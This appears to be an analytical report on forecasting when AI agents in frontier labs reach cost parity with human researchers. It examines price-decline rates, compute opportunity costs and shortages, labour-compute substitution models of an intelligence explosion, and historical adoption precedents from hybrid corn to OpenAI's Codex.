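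For AI R&D inside a frontier lab, a d of around 5 seems a reasonable starting point. The open-weight figures, the uncertain software figure and Denain's FrontierMath example are all close to that. Sensible slow and fast cases are 3 and 13. A threefold fall might be too pessimistic even for algorithms alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI could speed up its own development, uses Gundlach and colleagues' 3.2-fold estimate but notes that other measures of efficiency are improving much faster.

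### Where the projection can go wrong

Benchmark prices may not match the cost of long research tasks. Of Gundlach and colleagues' three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to a lab's daily work, but it has the weakest evidence, with 13 data points and an interval that includes no fall in price. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office tasks, reports that a small recent model beats GPT-4's 2024 result for about a hundredth of the cost, a fall of roughly tenfold a year. But sending emails and updating calendars is much simpler than running a research project.

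Cheap models may also look better on benchmarks than they are. Denain notes that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Contamination, where test questions end up in training data, is another risk. When Zhu excluded benchmarks with signs of contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a benchmark that ranks models correctly also gives the right value of d.

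Inference is only part of the cost of an attempt. The figures from *PhysDesignBench* leave out simulations and infrastructure, and an agent doing AI research may use far more chip time on experiments than on its own reasoning. Better inference algorithms don't make those experiments cheaper. In the 30-hour example, suppose each attempt also needs $2,000 of experiments that the researcher would not have run. That leaves only $1,000 for inference, so M rises from 10 to 30. If inference prices fall fivefold a year, the delay grows from 1.4 to 2.1 years. If the extra experiments cost more than $3,000, falling inference prices alone will never bring the task to parity.

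API prices can also differ from the provider's inference costs. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the price decline may reflect subsidies. If a company sells inference at half its cost, the true M is twice as high as it appears. A markup has the opposite effect. If customers pay three times what it costs a lab to run its own model, the lab's M is a third of theirs, and if M falls fivefold a year, the lab reaches parity about eight months before they do.

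Changes in profit margins also distort the trend. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for competition mathematics is 11.7 for all models but 4.7 for open-weight ones, which suggests that competition cut margins as well as costs. A lab that uses its own model never paid those margins, so it gains nothing when they shrink. This is another reason to use a d of about 5 rather than 13 for a frontier lab. Even that rate assumes the lab can get better chips at lower prices, which a shortage could prevent.

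Finally, price trends can be measured only for tasks that AI can already do, because measuring a decline requires a cheaper model that later matches an earlier model's score. The trend therefore leaves out any kind of research on which no cheap model matches the expensive one. Prices have fallen fastest at the highest scores, which is some evidence against the idea that hard tasks stay expensive, but a high score on an exam is very different from a month of research. Comparing the cost per solved task can mislead in a similar way. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the model Hunyuan hy4 cost only $19 per solved task, but it solved only about one task in five, and these were probably among the easiest.

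A lab can avoid many of these problems by keeping a fixed set of its own research tasks and recording, every few months, the lowest cost at which any agent produces acceptable work. *AutoDataBench* (2026) provides a first measurement of this kind for one job in AI R&D, writing tasks to train models on. The cost per usable task ranged from $4.81 to $27.69 depending on the agent, including the cost of unusable ones. Repeating the measurement with new agents would directly give a value of d for that job. For tasks that no agent can yet do, forecasters still have to use a rate from easier work, and should give it a wide range.

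## Allowing for the price and scarcity of computing power

A frontier lab doesn't pay the API price to run its own agents, but the chips it uses for them can't also run experiments, train models or serve customers. The opportunity cost of compute is the value of the best other use of the same chips. Forecasters need this figure to judge whether a lab gains by running an agent, and it can be far below or far above the API price.

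### What a lab gives up to run an agent

In the earlier delegation example, a task takes a researcher three hours, which costs the lab $900. Reviewing an agent's attempt costs $150, and the attempt uses $60 of inference at API prices. The table shows how the average saving depends on what else the lab could do with the chips.

| Best other use of the chips | What the attempt costs the lab | Net saving at 46% success | Net saving at 23% success |
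|---|---|---|---|
| None, because they would stand idle | About $0 | $264 | $57 |
| Serving customers at the API price | $60 | $204 | −$3 |
| Running an experiment worth $300 | $300 | −$36 | −$243 |

The weaker agent is worth running on idle chips but not on chips that could serve paying customers. Even the stronger agent is not worth running if it displaces a $300 experiment.

The table leaves out the rent on the chips because a lab with a long contract owes the rent whatever it does with them. But if the lab can easily get more chips, it can rent enough for both the agent and the experiment, and the agent costs only the extra rent. The opportunity cost can therefore stay far above the rental price only while the lab can't quickly get more chips.

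Anthropic's share prospectus gives a rough idea of what chip time is worth to a lab. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. That is about two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute. The ratio was probably higher for compute that served customers, since research compute earns nothing directly. But an extra hour of chip time might earn less than the average if the customers willing to pay most already have what they want.

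The API price also understates the cost of a lab's agents if the lab is turning away work worth more than that price. When demand exceeds supply, a lab can raise its prices or turn work away, and in spring 2026 labs were turning work away. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes outages at Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to end its video generator, Sora. The investor Tunguz quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on things the company was "not pursuing because we don't have enough compute".

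A forecaster can include this in a cost-parity date by multiplying M, the factor by which AI is too expensive on the capability date, by the ratio of the opportunity cost to the API price. If the chips are worth three times the API price in another use, M triples. If costs fall fivefold a year, this delays cost parity by about eight months.

### Chip prices and shortages in 2026

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has become more expensive to rent, although ageing chips normally get cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for rent without a contract had sold out. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With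 Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These figures cover different kinds of deal, so they show the direction of prices more reliably than the size of the rise.

Newer chips have also become more expensive to rent. Tunguz puts the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour in spring 2026, up 48% in two months. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 an hour for one Blackwell model in late November. Because an implied price is an estimate, these figures don't establish that rents more than doubled between spring and November.

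The shortage extends beyond processors. SemiAnalysis attributes higher prices for memory, fibre-optic cable, data-centre space and gas turbines to the same surge in demand. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, so a memory shortage can hold up deliveries even when factories can make enough processors.

In June, Mantell and Stewart reported an informal estimate by two of their Epoch AI colleagues that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year while demand was growing about 10-fold. If these rates are even roughly right, higher prices or rationing will have to keep use within capacity.

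A shortage also slows the fall in the cost of AI work. Better algorithms account for about 3.2-fold of the 4.6-fold yearly fall in open-weight prices, and cheaper hardware accounts for the rest. If the same computing power became 40% more expensive each year, prices would fall only about 2.3-fold a year. A task that starts out ten times too expensive would then take 2.8 years to reach cost parity instead of 1.5. A lab with long contracts might not pay the higher rents, but its opportunity cost would still rise if customers were willing to pay more for the same chips.

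Labs have responded by promising to spend heavily. Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, according to Forlini, who separately lists $125.2 billion in data-centre lease payments and deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. Together these come to about $800 billion, which matches the total in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But these commitments do little for researchers who need chips now, because the contracts run for up to 20 years and between $125 billion and $150 billion of the capacity doesn't start until 2028 or later.

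Even during a worldwide chip shortage, frontier labs can add chips faster than the world as a whole by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. Forecasts should therefore allow for the possibility that a lab's computing power keeps growing during a shortage.

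### How labs divide their chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate relies on press reports of investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the final quarter. Only about 10% of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Final runs also took a minority of the research budget at two smaller Chinese companies, about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

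OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled in 2025, and the company split that year's compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, although Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

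None of these figures shows how much compute went to agents doing research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that in 2027 the leading lab would use 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If so, experiments would use 3.5 to 7 times as much compute as running the agents, and a forecaster who counted only inference would miss most of the compute used for automated research.

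### Can extra labour replace experiments?

If agents make research labour plentiful while chips stay scarce, research speeds up only as far as labour can replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is 2 and relative wages double, compute per researcher quadruples. If σ is 0, the ratio doesn't change, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

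Economists often use this formula to combine the two inputs into a total research effort, F:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed, and AI multiplies labour by 100. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ) and research effort rises 10-fold. If σ is 0.5, research effort slightly less than doubles, and no amount of extra labour could raise it more than 2-fold, because fixed compute limits research effort whenever σ is below 1.

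Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and tested how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to chip prices. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. Changing one assumption gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

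The estimate of 2.58 assumes that every unit of computing power is equally useful to researchers, whatever the size of the lab's latest model. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and labs bought far more of it per employee, as they would if computing power were a good substitute for employees.

The estimate of −0.10 instead assumes that researchers need experiments close in scale to the largest training runs, which grew enormously. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest run becomes a hundred times bigger, an experiment at 1% of that run's size costs ten times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu found that the price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on them. If labs could easily have replaced experiments with researchers, that share would have fallen.

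Neither number is reliable enough to use alone. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that each lab always used one third as much compute for research as for training. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but the estimates could be wrong if it changed over time. The −0.10 is especially vulnerable, because a constant fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run never changed. The 2.58 falls to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices differently. It also changed when they added the size of training runs to the regression, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were all that mattered.

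### When AI can do only some of the tasks

Compute for experiments is only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers human labour, data, and compute for training and inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, models how human labour and inference compute limit research.

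The model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do, α, from how much research output it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Multiplying this output per unit by the lab's inference compute gives its AI labour, X, measured in researcher equivalents. Doing a task better counts as more output, so one excellent attempt can be worth several adequate ones. If L is human labour, and the lab assigns people and AI to tasks in the best way, its research capacity is

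R = (α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As before, ρ is (σ − 1)/σ, but σ now measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another. The formula applies when α is no greater than X/(L + X). Above that, there isn't enough AI labour to cover all the tasks AI could do, so people do some of them and capacity is L + X.

The table uses Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ and sets human labour at 1, so capacity without AI is also 1.

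| AI labour | Capacity if AI can do half the tasks | Capacity if AI can do four fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 62 |

When AI can do half the tasks, going from 10 to 100 units of AI labour raises research capacity by only about a quarter, because people still have to do the other half. Teaching AI more tasks would help much more. But if the lab has only one unit of AI labour, teaching AI more tasks adds nothing, because that is too little to spread over them.

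The ceiling in the last row is L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), and it is very sensitive to σ. With half the tasks automatable, it rises from 2 to 59 as σ goes from 0 to 0.83, the range Tadepalli considers. The central value of σ comes from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy, so a forecaster should try several values.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one lab's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If even a small share of tasks still needed people, that share would largely determine how much all this AI labour could achieve.

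Research speed also rises more slowly than research capacity, because people and agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If speed rises with the square root of capacity, a capacity of 4.3 makes research about 2.1 times as fast.

Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra chips or people, a scenario known as a software-driven intelligence explosion. For this to happen, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the AI labour that the same chips provide and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for AI labour, which is barely enough, and 3.45 for the ceiling.

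Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI output per unit of compute improves. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The same rate helps determine how quickly AI work becomes affordable, so measuring it better would improve both forecasts.

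The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the 49% is not evidence about whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion.

To allow for experiments, a forecaster can use the capacity from Tadepalli's formula as the labour input in Whitfill and Wu's formula. The table does this for a capacity of 4.3, with equal weights on labour and experiment compute. Research effort without AI is set to 1, and σ here is the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute.

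| Compute left for experiments | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much, to make room for agents | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| The same as before | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Twice as much | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, a lab that halves its experiments to free compute for agents ends up with less research effort than it had without AI. The disagreement about σ matters much less if the lab can double its experiment compute. Because the evidence on σ is so weak, forecasters should use the whole range of estimates and put at least as much work into estimating how many chips the lab will have.

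### Ways around a shortage of experiments

Researchers who doubt that compute will be a serious bottleneck often point out that experiments can be small. If a run a thousandth of the size of the largest one reliably predicts what will happen at full scale, a lab can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale run. Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their model but show that it doesn't change their conclusions if it stays fixed. It loosens the bottleneck over time only if it keeps growing, for example because AI gets better at predicting large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and think more research could plausibly improve the methods. But they also warn that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, and consider the evidence on compute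 bottlenecks mixed.

AI could also help labs choose better experiments. If one experiment in ten leads to a useful improvement, and better judgment raises that to one in five, the same chips produce twice as many improvements. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI is already better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But even perfect choices could only multiply the success rate by ten in this example. Epoch AI's staff also found that agents had trouble turning promising ideas into runnable experiments, so a lab can't yet count on the full benefit.

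Labs can also run more experiments by wasting less chip time. Denain and Wu note that research uses chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments. An agent that restarts crashed jobs overnight frees chip time without the lab buying more chips. If chips did useful work 45% of the time instead of 30%, the lab could run 50% more experiments. OpenAI's agents already monitor training runs, so this gain may come sooner than better research judgment.

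More efficient training methods may help less than they seem to. They reduce the computing power a given experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu observe that they improve the largest training runs by the same proportion. If a lab uses the gain to train a more capable model on the same chips, and its experiments have to scale up with that model, it can't run more of them than before.

A lab could avoid this by keeping its largest training runs the same size. It could then run more experiments for each large run as its supply of chips grew. It could also keep improving an existing model with further training. This would help with another problem Chan and colleagues raise, that large training runs can take three months or more and extra labour may not shorten them much. They consider it unclear how far this approach can go. The lab would also give up any gains from a larger model, and its competitors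 might train larger models anyway.

The measured speed-up at Anthropic suggests, as Davidson argued, that a shortage of compute for experiments isn't yet cancelling the gains from extra labour. But even a σ of 0.5 allows some speed-up when AI supplies only a few times as much labour as people do, so we can't infer from this result what would happen with a hundred times as much.

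## Choosing a precedent from the history of technology adoption

Even when an agent can do a task affordably and a lab has the chips to run it, people still have to start using it. Forecasters often estimate how long that will take from how quickly an earlier technology spread. Depending on which precedent they choose, the estimate can range from months to decades. Electric motors took about thirty years to spread through American factories, while OpenAI's staff adopted the company's coding agent in about ten months.

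### Measuring the speed of adoption

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. Economists commonly describe this S-shape with a logistic curve:

s = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here s is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by time t, K is the ceiling, m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and b is the growth rate. If everyone eventually adopts, K is 1 and the formula rearranges to

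ln(s / (1 − s)) = b(t − m)

The left-hand side is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, at 10% adoption and ln(9), or about 2.2, at 90%. It rises by b each year, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/b years. Going from 10% to 50% takes half as long.

### Hybrid corn spread fastest where it paid most

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn seed through US states and farming districts. Breeders made the seed by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded about 15% to 20% more than older varieties. Griliches used the curves to summarize how places differed in when adoption started, how fast it went and where it levelled off. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explained all three differences mainly by profit.

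Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted 10% of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, but those in parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that level until after 1948. Southern farmers started later partly because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each area, and good southern ones began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the places where they could sell the most seed.

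Once farmers could buy suitable hybrid seed, they switched to it faster where they gained more from it. A 15% increase in yield adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels, but only 3 on land that yields 20. An area with a growth rate of 1 took four years to go from planting hybrids on 12% of its corn land to planting them on 88%, and one with a rate of 0.5 took eight. In western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where yields were low and unpredictable, adoption levelled off at 30% to 60% because hybrids weren't profitable on the poorer land.

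Profit also affected how quickly farmers learned. Almost none planted hybrids on all their corn land the first time, and a large difference in yield takes fewer harvests to notice than a small one.

Areas with poor corn also tended to have poor farmers, so it is hard to tell whether low profits or poverty slowed adoption. Griliches pointed to the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers weren't especially poor but still adopted slowly. Edwin Mansfield, another economist, found a similar pattern for industrial inventions such as diesel locomotives. Most of the variation in how fast they spread came from how profitable they were and how large an initial investment they needed.

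Griliches treated the date when hybrids reached 10% of an area's corn land as the date when good seed became available there. Ranking areas by this date gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the year when hybrids first clearly outyielded the old varieties (rank correlation 0.93). A forecaster can similarly treat the cost-parity date as roughly the date when AI does 10% of the work, then add 2.2/b to estimate when it will do half, or 4.4/b to estimate when it will do 90%.

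This shortcut assumes that b stays constant. Looking back on the corn study, Griliches was "not entirely happy" with a curve driven only by time, and had also tried making adoption depend directly on profitability. The assumption matters more for AI than for corn because the cost of a given AI task may fall fivefold in a year, which could speed up adoption partway through.

### Factories had to change before electric motors paid off

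Corn farmers could try a new seed on a few acres, but factory owners in the 1890s had a harder choice. In a 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David used that choice to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop production across a room. The first factories to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave each machine one. They could then arrange machines to suit the work rather than the shafts, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

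Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900, as Pethokoukis (2023) recounts in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. By 1929, about 45 years after their first use in a factory, the share was 78%. A logistic curve through 5% in 1900 and 78% in 1929 takes about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Output per hour of factory work also grew slowly at first, rising 28% in the two decades to 1919 and then 72% in the next ten years, according to figures in Devine's paper. This timing fits David's argument that the large gains came from redesigned factories, though other things also changed in the 1920s.

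David gave two main reasons for the delay. Owners had steam-powered plants that still worked, and it didn't pay to scrap them. It also took time for enough of the country's architects and engineers to learn how to design an electric factory.

The first reason is cost. In 1891, electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but steam was still cheaper for plants that used a lot. Much of the thirty years therefore passed before electrification was worth the money for many factories. A forecaster who adds thirty years to the date when AI reaches cost parity would be counting that part of the delay twice.

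### Why the 45-year average is a poor guide

The most quoted figure for technology adoption comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The study covered 15 technologies, including transport, telecommunications, electricity and computing, in 166 countries over two centuries. *How do new technologies diffuse* extends the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and gives an average of 41 years.

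This lag is the time until a technology arrives in a country. It corresponds to the start of the curve for hybrid corn and doesn't measure how long adoption takes once it has begun. The average also includes many countries far from where the technology was invented. A frontier lab that uses its own agent is like the inventor, so its arrival lag is close to zero.

The variation in adoption lags is more useful to a forecaster than the average. In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn estimated an average lag of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance, and differences between countries for 18%. Newer technologies were adopted sooner, a trend that began long before computers. A forecaster should therefore look for a technology that resembles AI agents in the ways that affect adoption, and give little weight to an average across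 steamships, telephones and steel furnaces.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) also found that technologies don't follow a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them. The share of people who own a phone can't pass 100%, but the number of calls each of them makes can keep growing. Similarly, a logistic curve may fit the share of a lab's researchers who use agents but poorly predict how much work the agents do.

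### Productivity can fall before it rises

Companies preparing to use a new technology spend money and staff time on retraining people, redesigning processes and developing new products, but their accounts seldom record this as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how this distorts productivity statistics. The spending counts as a cost immediately, but the know-how it creates doesn't count as output, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, the know-how helps produce ordinary output, and measured productivity growth is too high.

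Suppose a company's 100 engineers normally deliver 100 software features a year. One year, 20 of them prepare the company's code and train their colleagues to use agents, so only 80 features are delivered. The next year, all 100 engineers work on features again and deliver 130. Measured productivity falls by 20% and then rises by more than 60%, but the real improvement over the old way of working is 30%.

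Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate this hidden investment. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, some of the difference may be know-how that the accounts leave out. In the version published in 2021, they calculate that counting hidden investment related to computer hardware and software raises US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. The effect of AI was still small at the time.

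This method relies on share prices being roughly right, which is a risky assumption during a boom. Forecasters also can't use the J-curve to tell how long the dip will last, or whether productivity will recover at all, because a technology that doesn't work would also cost money and produce nothing. So when early AI tools slow developers down, the slowdown is weak evidence about later productivity in either direction. It is a reason to check whether a team is spending time on tools and training that could make it more productive later.

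### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew on this history in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known case for slow adoption. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates four stages: new AI methods, the products built on them, early adoption, and later adaptation by people and organisations. Fast progress in methods doesn't guarantee fast progress in the other stages.

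Narayanan and Kapoor draw part of their evidence from about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because mistakes can do serious harm and complicated models are hard to test. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many people use chatbots but spend little time on them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

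AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these arguments concern the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. If adoption follows a logistic curve, that rate implies about 19 months to go from 10% to 90%.

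These surveys are good evidence that people will try a general-purpose chatbot quickly, because it needs no new equipment and little training, but much weaker evidence that they hand work over to it. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan counts as a user but still writes the plan. So the AI Futures Project can be right that adoption is fast even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it is shallow. *AI is not normal technology*, a later reply to the essay, likewise accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but still predicts that AI will change human life more than any earlier technology.

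The two sides are closer on AI research itself than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and expect its automation to increase gradually. They don't claim that labs will be slow to use their own tools. The AI Futures Project thinks worries about slow adoption "lose most of their force" inside labs, which face little regulation and have staff who are very good at using AI. It also expects a gradual increase, but points out that exponential growth is gradual too.

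Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project disagree more about the effects of using AI in labs. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress grows in proportion to the amount of research, because AI researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas. They cite a study of 241 subjects in which new ideas were less likely to break through in fields that published more papers. They also hold that AI affects society mainly through its deployment, so even very fast progress in methods would take a long time to change the economy. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to speed up until AI is capable enough to overcome many of the obstacles to its own deployment.

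The hospital evidence is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI labs will use agents for research, though crowding around popular ideas could still limit how much research speeds up after they do.

*Lab vs. Life* offers a more useful distinction, between tasks with fast trials and tasks with slow ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed three hours of training to surpass every human at chess, because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about 20 years, because each stage needs careful trials on real roads. AI research includes both kinds of task. A lab can test in minutes whether new code runs faster, but may need months and a large training run to learn whether a new method works at full scale.

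### Testing the precedents against Codex

The spread of OpenAI's agent Codex shows how fast adoption can be in favourable conditions. About 40% of OpenAI's employees used it in August 2025 and nearly 98% by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* (2026). The left-hand side of the logistic formula rose from −0.41 at 40% to 3.89 at 98%, a rise of 4.30 in ten months, so b is 0.43 a month. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/0.43, or about ten months.

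The curve is fitted to only two points, so they can't show whether it is the right curve. It puts the 10% date in April 2025, when OpenAI first released Codex in a limited form. That is plausible if staff had early access. It puts the 90% date in February 2026. The time between these dates is sensitive to the final share, with 97% giving 11 months and 99% giving 9. If staff had already reached 98% by March, it would be about 7 months.

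| Technology | What the share measures | Observations | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, growth rate of 1 | Corn land | 12% to 88% in 4 years | 4.4 years |
| Hybrid corn, growth rate of 0.5 | Corn land | 12% to 88% in 8 years | 8.8 years |
| Electric motors in US factories | Power driving machinery | About 5% in 1900, 78% in 1929 | About 30 years |
| AI among legal professionals | People who use it | 19% to 79% in a year | About 19 months |
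| Codex at OpenAI | Employees who use it | About 40% in August 2025, 98% in June 2026 | About 10 months |

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reports that, outside OpenAI, the share of organisations' active users who used Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to 17.3% by June 2026. Adoption would take about 14 months to go from 10% to 90% if "just above zero" means 1%, or about 8 months if it means 0.1%. These organisations could be adopting Codex as fast as OpenAI did, but later. OpenAI's fitted curve passes 17% in May 2025, about 13 months before they reached that level.

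Those estimates assume that everyone at these organisations will eventually use Codex. If only 30% ever do, adoption is already past its halfway point. As with corn in western Kansas, a low ceiling on adoption can matter more than a slow start, and early data provide little information about where that ceiling is.

The change was faster still in some parts of OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues report that in January 2026, legal and recruiting staff there produced almost none of their AI output with Codex, while engineers produced more than half of theirs that way. The share in legal and recruiting rose to about 20% by early April and to about 75% within another month. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take less than two months. The company was running training sessions at the time, and the tools had improved since the engineers started.

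OpenAI's staff therefore probably spent part of the ten months waiting for a better product, much as Alabama's farmers had to wait for a suitable hybrid. If so, ten months overestimates how long staff take to adopt a tool that is already good enough for their work.

However, ten months probably underestimates how long a lab takes to hand over a task, because using a tool is a much smaller step. Johnston and colleagues' comparison of the three groups counts anyone who used Codex at least once in 28 days. The farmers who planted a few acres of hybrids had also adopted them in this weak sense. About 40% of requests to Codex that June involved no outside tool, so some were probably little more than conversation. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, a substantial amount of delegated work but far from a full day's.

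A forecaster could conclude from the same data that adoption had barely begun or was nearly complete, depending on the measure used. In outside organisations, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their AI output with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the engineers' combined AI output because its users used it heavily.

Some of Johnston and colleagues' other measures come closer to showing that people have handed work over to agents. In one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had at least five agents working at once, while about two thirds of users at other organisations never had more than one. Users can also save instructions for a recurring job as a "skill". At OpenAI, 96.2% of active Codex users used a skill that week, compared with 30.4% at other organisations. Someone who saves instructions for a weekly job has gone further towards handing it over than someone who tries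 the agent once. These figures measure use rather than useful output, and they all come from the company that sells Codex, as The Next Web points out.

### What makes a precedent suitable

Who owns the tool affects when adoption can start. Farmers in Alabama had to wait because breeders had better markets elsewhere. Frontier labs build their own agents, so OpenAI's experience is a better precedent for Anthropic or Google DeepMind than any technology that users had to buy. For an outside company that rents the same agent, a lag of 13 months behind OpenAI is a more realistic starting point.

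Adoption, once started, takes longer when it requires more redesign, which was the main reason factories took so long to switch to electric motors. Johnston and colleagues expect agents to spread faster than factory electrification because companies can try new ways of working without replacing buildings and machines. This is persuasive for writing code, where an agent can work in the same files as an engineer, but less so for deciding which experiments get scarce chips, since a lab would have to change who makes decisions and who answers for mistakes. Software teams also have to reorganise how they review work, which can be expensive even without physical changes.

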